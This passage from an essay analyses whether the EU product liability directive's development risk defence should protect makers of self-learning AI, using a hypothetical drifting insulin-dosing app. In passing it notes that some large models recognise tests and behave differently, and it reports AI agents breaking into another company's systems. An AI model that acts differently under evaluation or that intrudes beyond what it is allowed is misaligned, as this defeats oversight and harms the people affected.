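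The German government reads the provision in much the same way. In the reasons for its bill (Bundestag *Drucksache 21/4297*), it says the relevant date is when the product leaves the manufacturer's control. It concludes that a manufacturer that still controls the product has to follow scientific progress and correct defects that become discoverable.

That date is too late if a court takes it literally. Suppose the overdose had happened in September 2027, two months before the paper came out. The app would still be within the company's control at the trial, so the court would have to count research that nobody could have read when the user was hurt. A court would do better to count only research available by the time of the injury. The directive does not set this cut-off, and a claimant could object that strict liability has never depended on whether the manufacturer could have prevented the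 harm. But the defence exists for dangers nobody could have known about, and it would be of little use if a paper published after the accident could defeat it.

In the original case, the paper was four months old when the user had her seizure. The company may argue that it needed those months to build and check an update. But the defence fails from the day the paper becomes accessible if the court follows the English blood judgment, which allowed no time to react.

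According to recital 51, the directive does not oblige manufacturers to provide updates. Wagner finds this mysterious, because a manufacturer that withholds a necessary update may be liable for the resulting damage, which he regards as an implied duty to provide it. If the company had sent a fix in December 2027 and the user had carelessly failed to install it, a court could reduce or refuse her compensation under Article 13(2).

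If the company had sold the software on a sealed device, it would have no control through updates after the sale, so the court would normally judge knowledge as of January 2027 and ignore the November paper. The user could still argue that the company authorised every later change by designing the device to rewrite its own dosing rules. Recital 50 gives her some support, since it mentions machine-learning algorithms and treats software as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer supplied it. But it is hard to argue that a company controls a device it can neither observe nor correct, and Wagner's account of the directive, in which liability depends on control, supports the company.

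The later-defect defence would probably not protect the maker of the sealed device either. The learning method that produced the drift was already in the device when it was sold, so the company could hardly show that the defect arose afterwards. But the earlier date for judging knowledge gives manufacturers a reason to sell products they can't update. A court could discourage this by finding that an insulin device that can't be corrected is defective for that reason alone.

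Under Article 17, a claim usually expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. Izquierdo Grau doubts that a fixed limit suits a product that keeps changing, unless its learning counts as such a modification.

### How specific the undiscoverable defect must be

The company's defence fails in the original case because of the paper. If the device was sealed, or the injury came in September 2027, the company can still argue that nobody knew about the drift at the relevant date. The user will answer that it was already common knowledge that learning systems can fail in ways their designers don't expect.

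Good technical evidence supports her answer. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* that a model can behave erratically in situations that its training data barely covered, or when it has fitted that data too closely. A system that keeps learning can also suffer "catastrophic forgetting", in which new patterns suddenly erase old ones. For example, after months of readings from a healthy user, the insulin app might lose what it had learned about dosing during an illness.

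Izquierdo Grau argued in his 2024 article that unpredictability comes with every product containing AI, so a manufacturer cannot treat it as an unknown risk. Recital 32 supports this view, as do the blood and airbag cases, in which English and German judges described the danger in general terms. The company also chose a design that changes after sale, presumably because this made the app more attractive.

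This argument is difficult to accept because it would deny the defence to every learning AI system. Fernández Llorca and colleagues report that a Commission expert group had suggested this in 2019. The legislature could have adopted the suggestion explicitly, but the 2024 directive kept the defence for software without any such exception. Izquierdo Grau himself quotes Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas, who expected the defence to be especially important for learning algorithms in automated vehicles. The argument also relies on recital 32, which is about whether a product is defective, and the court decides that before it considers any exemption.

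Wagner's view would help the company even more. He treats foreseeability as part of the definition of a defect, so that a manufacturer is liable only for harm that was reasonably foreseeable. But Article 11(1)(e) places the burden of proof on the manufacturer, which would have little left to prove if claimants had to prove foreseeability.

The change of wording doesn't settle the matter. The 1985 text referred to discovering "the existence of the defect", and the new one refers to discovering "the defectiveness". The new wording slightly favours the user, because someone can discover that a product is unsafe without knowing why. However, the recitals use both expressions, so the drafters probably meant no change.

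A sensible middle position is to ask whether accessible knowledge described the hazard closely enough for an engineer to look for it or guard against it. The statement that learning systems sometimes fail is too vague. A warning that a dosing model can reinforce its own early errors, because its doses influence the readings it learns from, would be specific enough even if nobody had seen this happen in the company's app. This is close to the German test for airbags, which was based on the general risk of the chosen design.

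The user may be able to avoid the dispute over how specifically to describe the drift, because she chooses which defect to prove. If a maximum dose would have prevented the seizure, she can say that the defect was the lack of a maximum, which any competent engineer could have noticed in January 2027. The dispute matters most when each dose looked reasonable and only the trend was dangerous.

The table assumes that she relies on the drift and that a court stops counting knowledge at the injury.

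| Case | Knowledge counts up to | If the drift itself must be undiscoverable | If the known tendency to fail is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates possible, injury in March 2028 | March 2028 | Defence fails because of the paper | Defence fails |
| No updates possible, injury in March 2028 | January 2027 | Defence succeeds if nobody could have found the drift by then | Defence fails |
| Updates possible, injury in September 2027 | September 2027 | Defence succeeds if nobody could have found the drift by then | Defence fails |

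### Tests and records

If "discoverable" means findable with existing methods, how the researchers found the drift matters more than when they published it. If they only ran the app through a simulated year of recorded blood-sugar readings, anyone could have done the same in January 2027, and the paper would be evidence against the company in all three cases. If they needed a new technique, or data from thousands of users, which did not exist before the sale, the paper would help the company in the second case and perhaps the third.

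The company might also have found the problem by giving the same readings to the learning app and a frozen copy and comparing their doses, or by simulating sudden changes in diet, exercise or health. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that the proposed AI Act, the EU's safety law for AI, allowed a high-risk system to keep learning without a new assessment only if its provider had determined the changes in advance. A company under such a rule could hardly claim that nobody could study how its app would change. Testing is less conclusive for an app built on a large general-purpose model, since some of these models can recognise a test, which makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

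The company's best evidence would be an archived copy of the January 2027 version. An independent expert could run the tests available at the relevant date on it and see whether the drift appeared. Reports of the company's own tests would help if they covered months of learning and found nothing, but they would not be enough, because another laboratory's methods might have found the drift. A dated literature search has the same weakness, because the court would also consider available knowledge that the search missed.

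User complaints could defeat the company's defence. If several users had reported unexplained low blood sugar in the summer of 2027, the user injured in September could argue that the company had the means to discover the drift before the paper appeared. An internal test that showed the drift would damage the defence even more, provided the court counted the company's own secret research as accessible. Article 9 at least makes such a test more likely to come to light.

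Fernández Llorca and colleagues, writing mainly about robots and drones, say that an expert would need technical documentation and the system's logs from the few minutes around an accident. That would be far too little for the insulin app. An expert would need many months of the user's readings and recommended doses, regular snapshots of her version of the model over that period, and a record of every update. If the law requires the app to log its operation and it cannot, the court will presume a defect. The company would then have to prove that the defect was undiscoverable, even though it would lack the data that could show how the defect arose.

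## Deciding whether the law should keep the defence for AI

A legislature can keep the defence for AI, abolish it for every product, remove it for some products, or keep it and pay victims from a compensation scheme. The choice is different for AI because the producer often receives data from every user and can change the product after selling it. A bad update can also injure many people within days, and the company that sent it may be small and poorly insured.

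### Control and data

The main official advice against the defence is *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a report to the Commission by the independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. The group recommended that a producer be strictly liable for defects in digital technology, even those that appear after sale, as long as it still controls the updates. It added that a "development risk defence should not apply". In its view, the law allocates losses badly when it cannot place them on those who controlled the risk, benefited from the activity, or could most cheaply have prevented the harm or insured against it. A company that collects its users' data and updates their software will often fit all these descriptions.

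The data probably matter more than the updates. A drug company learns of many side effects only when doctors and patients report them, whereas the maker of an insulin app that uploads every reading may have evidence of overdoses before anybody else. If courts treat a defect as undiscoverable until somebody has discovered it, this company has a reason not to examine the readings. The 2024 directive counts knowledge gained while the product is under the manufacturer's control, but that doesn't help if the only company with the data never looks. A legislature could deal with much of this problem without abolishing the defence, by stating that a defect is discoverable if existing methods and the producer's own data would have revealed it.

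Izquierdo Grau fears that the defence would leave people injured by AI without a claim, and in his 2024 article he wants the law to abolish it for AI or courts to read it very narrowly. He argues that AI is more predictable than it looks, since an automated car draws on the experience of its whole fleet, and manufacturers can check a European vulnerability database for security flaws before updating their products. These are good reasons to think that many AI defects are discoverable, but the defence already fails for discoverable defects. They give little reason to think that the remaining defects are discoverable, because a database lists only flaws that somebody has found, and a fleet has no record of a situation that none of its cars has encountered. Izquierdo Grau would also keep the defence for medicines and food, although he reports that Spain denies it for those products.

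A better argument against the defence is that, under the 2024 directive, it mainly defeats the claims of the earliest victims. People injured after the hazard becomes discoverable can recover compensation if the manufacturer can still update its product. The earliest victims' injuries may reveal the hazard, and the company then uses their data to correct its model, which makes later users safer. It is hard to see why these victims should bear their own losses when everyone else benefits from the discovery.

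### Equal treatment and benefits to others

The expert group also said that comparable risks should fall under similar liability regimes, which supports keeping the defence for AI. Suppose a conventional insulin pump and an app that learns are equally likely to have an undiscoverable fault. If only the app's maker lacks the defence, the app will cost more, and some patients will stay with the pump even if the app would have prevented more overdoses. Abolishing the defence for every product would avoid this distortion, but it would also affect industries that don't use AI.

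In a passage on automated vehicles quoted by Izquierdo Grau, Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas would weigh the risks against the expected benefits and the cost of a safer design, while insisting that the risk of personal injury be minimal. Izquierdo Grau objects that this confuses the defence with the earlier question of whether the algorithm is defective. He is right about the legal test, but a legislature deciding whether to keep the defence can still consider the benefits. For example, an automated car that brakes sooner than a human driver protects pedestrians, and its maker can't charge them for that protection.

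Much other AI lacks this justification. The benefit of a dosing app goes mostly to the user, who gives money or data in exchange. Early use of a new technology can also show everyone whether it is safe, the benefit that Goeschl and Pfrommer modelled. But an AI company can keep much of what it learns to itself and use it to improve its product, so it has a commercial reason to sell early even if it must pay for the harm it causes.

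### When one fault injures many people

To see what each rule would mean for a small company, suppose one sends 100,000 users an update with a fault that nobody could have discovered. The fault injures 1,000 of them, and each loses €50,000, for a total of €50m. The company has €3m in assets and insurance that covers these claims up to €5m.

| Rule | Victims receive in total |
|---|---|
| Keep the defence | €0 |
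| Remove the defence | €8m |
| Remove the defence and require €30m of insurance | €33m |
| Keep the defence and have a scheme pay half of each loss | €25m |

Removing the defence bankrupts the company and gives its victims 16 cents for every euro they lost. That is better for them than nothing, but a legislature that wants them fully compensated also has to require insurance. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies thought compulsory insurance more suitable as the potential harm grows more frequent or severe and the operator less likely to be able to pay. But if insurers refuse to cover undiscoverable defects, compulsory insurance would keep small firms out and leave the market to companies rich enough to survive a claim.

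Article 12(2) of the 2024 directive gives small software firms some protection. A manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its own product can agree not to seek reimbursement from that firm for compensation paid to victims. The victims can still sue the small firm directly.

A company can also limit how many people it might injure by releasing an update in stages. If it sent the update to 1,000 users first and the fault appeared quickly, about ten people would be hurt and the loss would be €0.5m, which the company could pay. An insurer could make staged releases a condition of cover. They would help less with a slow drift like the one in the insulin app, because the company would have to wait months for the fault to appear before sending the update to everyone else.

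### Removing the defence for some AI

The expert group accepted that no single solution could suit every digital technology. It proposed making the defence depend on whether the producer still controls updates, which would give producers another reason to sell devices they cannot update.

A legislature could instead exclude products from the defence according to their use, such as AI that sets medicine doses or drives cars on public roads. This removes the defence where an undiscovered fault could do most harm and keeps it for products such as a photo editor or a spelling checker. The approach works less well for a general-purpose model that one customer uses to write advertisements and another uses to advise patients. The legislature would have to decide whether the exclusion covers the model's developer, who may not know about every use, or only the company that built the medical product.

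### Paying victims from a scheme

Article 8(5) of the European Union's 2024 directive lets member states compensate victims through existing national schemes for particular sectors, or set up new ones. It applies when nobody can be held liable under the directive, or when the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist. On its ordinary meaning, the first condition includes cases where the development risk defence succeeds. The money should preferably not come from public revenue. A levy of 0.25% on €10bn of annual AI sales would raise €25m, enough to pay half the losses in the example.

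The expert group proposed compensation funds only for people who are entitled to compensation under the liability rules but cannot collect it, so a person who lost because of the defence would get nothing. Article 8(5) is broader, but it only permits states to provide a compensation scheme and gives victims no right to one.

A compensation scheme funded by an industry levy suits harm that affects many people at once, because it spreads the cost across the whole industry. It also lets small firms stay in the market. Its weakness is that a company that never examines its data pays the same levy as one that does. The scheme could charge higher rates to companies with poor monitoring, but somebody would have to inspect them. It could also pay victims promptly and then pursue the company, since Article 5(2) allows claims by a person who has taken over a victim's right to compensation. The scheme,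 rather than the injured user, would then argue with the company over whether the defect was discoverable.

### How the EU kept the defence

BEUC (2020), which represents European consumer organisations, called for the defence to be abolished for all products. The Commission nevertheless kept it in its proposal of 28 September 2022, including for software. The recital explaining the defence referred to "a fair apportionment of risks". According to Izquierdo Grau, the accompanying memorandum reported that most consumer and business organisations consulted had opposed removing the defence, while legal opinion was more divided. BEUC's position shows that consumer groups did not all agree. The support of most respondents is a political reason for keeping the defence, and it does not answer the expert group's argument about control.

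The proposal would have made the law more favourable to producers in one respect by ending member states' power to exclude the defence. Finland and Luxembourg would have had to introduce it. In June 2023 the Council, where national governments sit, published amendments that restored this power with conditions. The final directive keeps the defence but, like the 1985 directive, lets member states depart from it.

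### Which states exclude it

Besides the general exclusions in Finland and Luxembourg, Izquierdo Grau reports narrower ones in Spain for medicines and food, in France for blood products and in Germany for pharmaceuticals. None of the narrower exclusions is specific to AI. All of these exclusions still apply to products that the 1985 directive governs.

For newer products, Article 18(1) lets a member state keep an existing exclusion if it notifies the Commission of the text by 9 December 2026. A few days before that deadline, a producer therefore can't assume that every old exclusion will carry over. The Commission must tell the other member states about the notifications, but Article 18 does not require it to publish them. Germany's liability for medicines may not depend on notification, because it dates from a 1976 statute and Article 2(4) preserves rights under special liability systems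 that existed on 30 July 1985.

Extending the directive to software creates a difficulty for Finland and Luxembourg. The maker of a downloadable app could argue that their exclusions of the defence never clearly covered software, so applying them to it would be a new measure subject to stricter conditions. The states could answer that they are keeping the same rule for all products and that the directive has changed what counts as a product. The states' reading seems better, since otherwise a state with a general exclusion would have to allow the defence for software alone. But Article 18(1) protects only "existing measures" and does not specify whether applying an old exclusion to software counts as one.

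### Whether a state could newly exclude AI

Article 18(2) allows a member state to introduce new exclusions from the defence, but Article 18(3) limits them to specific categories of products. The state must show that the exclusion is justified by a public interest, suitable for achieving its aim and no broader than necessary. It must then send the proposed text and its reasons to the Commission, which may issue an opinion within six months. The state must hold the measure back until the opinion arrives or the six months end. A state that sent in a proposal on 9 December 2026 might have to wait until 9 June 2027.

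An exclusion for all AI would be hard to justify. The AI Act's definition of an AI system covers software that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it includes both a film recommender and a surgical robot. A state would struggle to show that it needs to deny the defence to the film recommender's maker. An exclusion for AI that doses medicines or drives cars would be much easier to justify. When the Council explained its amendments, it named public health and public security among the interests that could justify an exclusion, and Spain's rule on medicines offers a model.

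A manufacturer might still object that a compensation scheme would help victims with less burden on industry. The state could reply that a scheme does not give the manufacturer the same reason to study its own data. This reply is good if the state excludes the defence to encourage research into hazards, but weaker if its only stated aim is compensation.

Izquierdo Grau welcomed the Council's version because it would let states deny the defence for AI, and expected the Commission's review to keep national laws uniform. That expectation seems optimistic, because the Commission's opinion does not bind the state and other states need not copy an exclusion, although the Commission could sue a state that broke the conditions. A company could also withhold its software from a small country that excludes the defence, which is easier with a download than with goods already in shops.

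A state could also make the operator of a dangerous AI system strictly liable for the harm the system causes, because Article 2(4) leaves in place national liability that rests on something other than a defect. The expert group recommended this for technologies that people operate in public spaces and that may typically cause significant harm. Its definition of an operator could include a company that continues to define a system's features and support it remotely. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, Bertolini (2025) also proposes strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single responsible operator. Under such a rule, an operator could not avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered a defect, unless the legislature added a similar defence.

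### Whether the AI Liability Directive would have helped

On the day it proposed the new product liability rules, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. Under that directive, a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing harm, and could have presumed a breach of duty if the company refused. If the claimant proved a relevant breach of duty that was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, the court could also have presumed that the breach did influence it. The claimant would still have had to show that the output caused the damage.

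This would have done little for most victims of undiscoverable defects. In the insulin case, a company that tested its app properly and could not have known of the drift was not careless. The proposed presumption would have linked a breach of duty to the app's output, so it could not have helped a user when the company had breached no duty.

It could have helped against a company that never looked for the defect. If a court reads "discoverable" as "already known", such a company can escape strict liability even though a routine simulation would have revealed the drift. But failing to run that simulation may well be negligent, and the 2024 directive leaves national negligence claims available. The disclosure rule could have given the user the test records she needed, and the presumption could have meant she did not have to prove how the missing test affected a particular dose. She would have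 had a similar advantage if the company had neglected a legal duty to monitor the app after sale.

The proposal also covered harms that product liability law does not, such as discrimination. In September 2024 the European Parliament's research service recommended broadening the proposal and adding strict liability, according to Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*. Strict liability would have changed the result for the careful insulin company too, provided the new rules had no development risk defence.

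### The withdrawal and the split in Parliament

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Jozef Síkela, a member of the Commission, emphasised different reasons when he spoke to Parliament on 22 October 2026. He said that the Commission had supported the proposal, but the Council was reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He added that the AI Act and the new product liability rules already covered some of the same issues.

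In that debate, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, said the withdrawal was a big mistake. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak said that when a phone charger explodes, people hold its manufacturer liable, and asked why AI companies should be treated differently. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had argued in an interview that fines under the Act punish companies without compensating anyone, and that victims still struggle to prove fault and causation.

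Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the Socialists and Greens were living on a "different planet" if they wanted more regulation while European developers fell behind American and Chinese competitors. She thought the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Axel Voss of Germany, another conservative, disagreed with her on liability and proposed an international inspection regime that would include liability requirements.

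Benifei's point about fines is correct, and Kokalari does not answer it by relying on the AI Act. Her case would be stronger if she relied on the 2024 directive, which eases proof for people injured by AI but had not yet applied to any product. The Commission must evaluate the directive by 9 December 2030 and report on its costs, its benefits and the availability of insurance. Waiting for that report would give a legislature better evidence but would disadvantage people injured in the meantime.

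From 9 December 2026, AI companies and phone charger makers face the same product liability rules, and both can plead the development risk defence. Van Sparrentak's comparison between them therefore does not support denying the defence only to AI companies. That would hold AI companies to a higher standard, which needs a separate justification, such as their control over data and updates.

She also wanted new rules to cover the testing and development of AI, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. The 2024 directive is poorly suited to that kind of harm whether or not the defence exists. It compensates only natural persons, and a manufacturer is exempt if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, made a similar point about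 gaps in the protection of people and businesses, in an interview with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

### The British proposal

The United Kingdom, no longer bound by EU law, is considering the same question. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, opened a consultation on extending product liability to software and AI. Its provisional proposals, listed on its *Product liability* page, include keeping the existing defences and updating them to work for digital products.

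One obvious such update would be to change the date at which knowledge is judged. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, that date is generally when the producer supplied the product. An app's maker could therefore disregard research published a month after the sale, even if the maker could have sent every user a correction the next day. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Law Commission's terms of reference included the question of whether the defence needs amending because producers can update software over time. Counting knowledge that emerges while the producer can still supply updates would bring British law close to the 2024 directive and remove much of the defence's value to AI companies without abolishing it.

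The Law Commission also proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect and a way to share the risk in cases with exceptional problems of evidence. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the final recommendations are due in late 2027.
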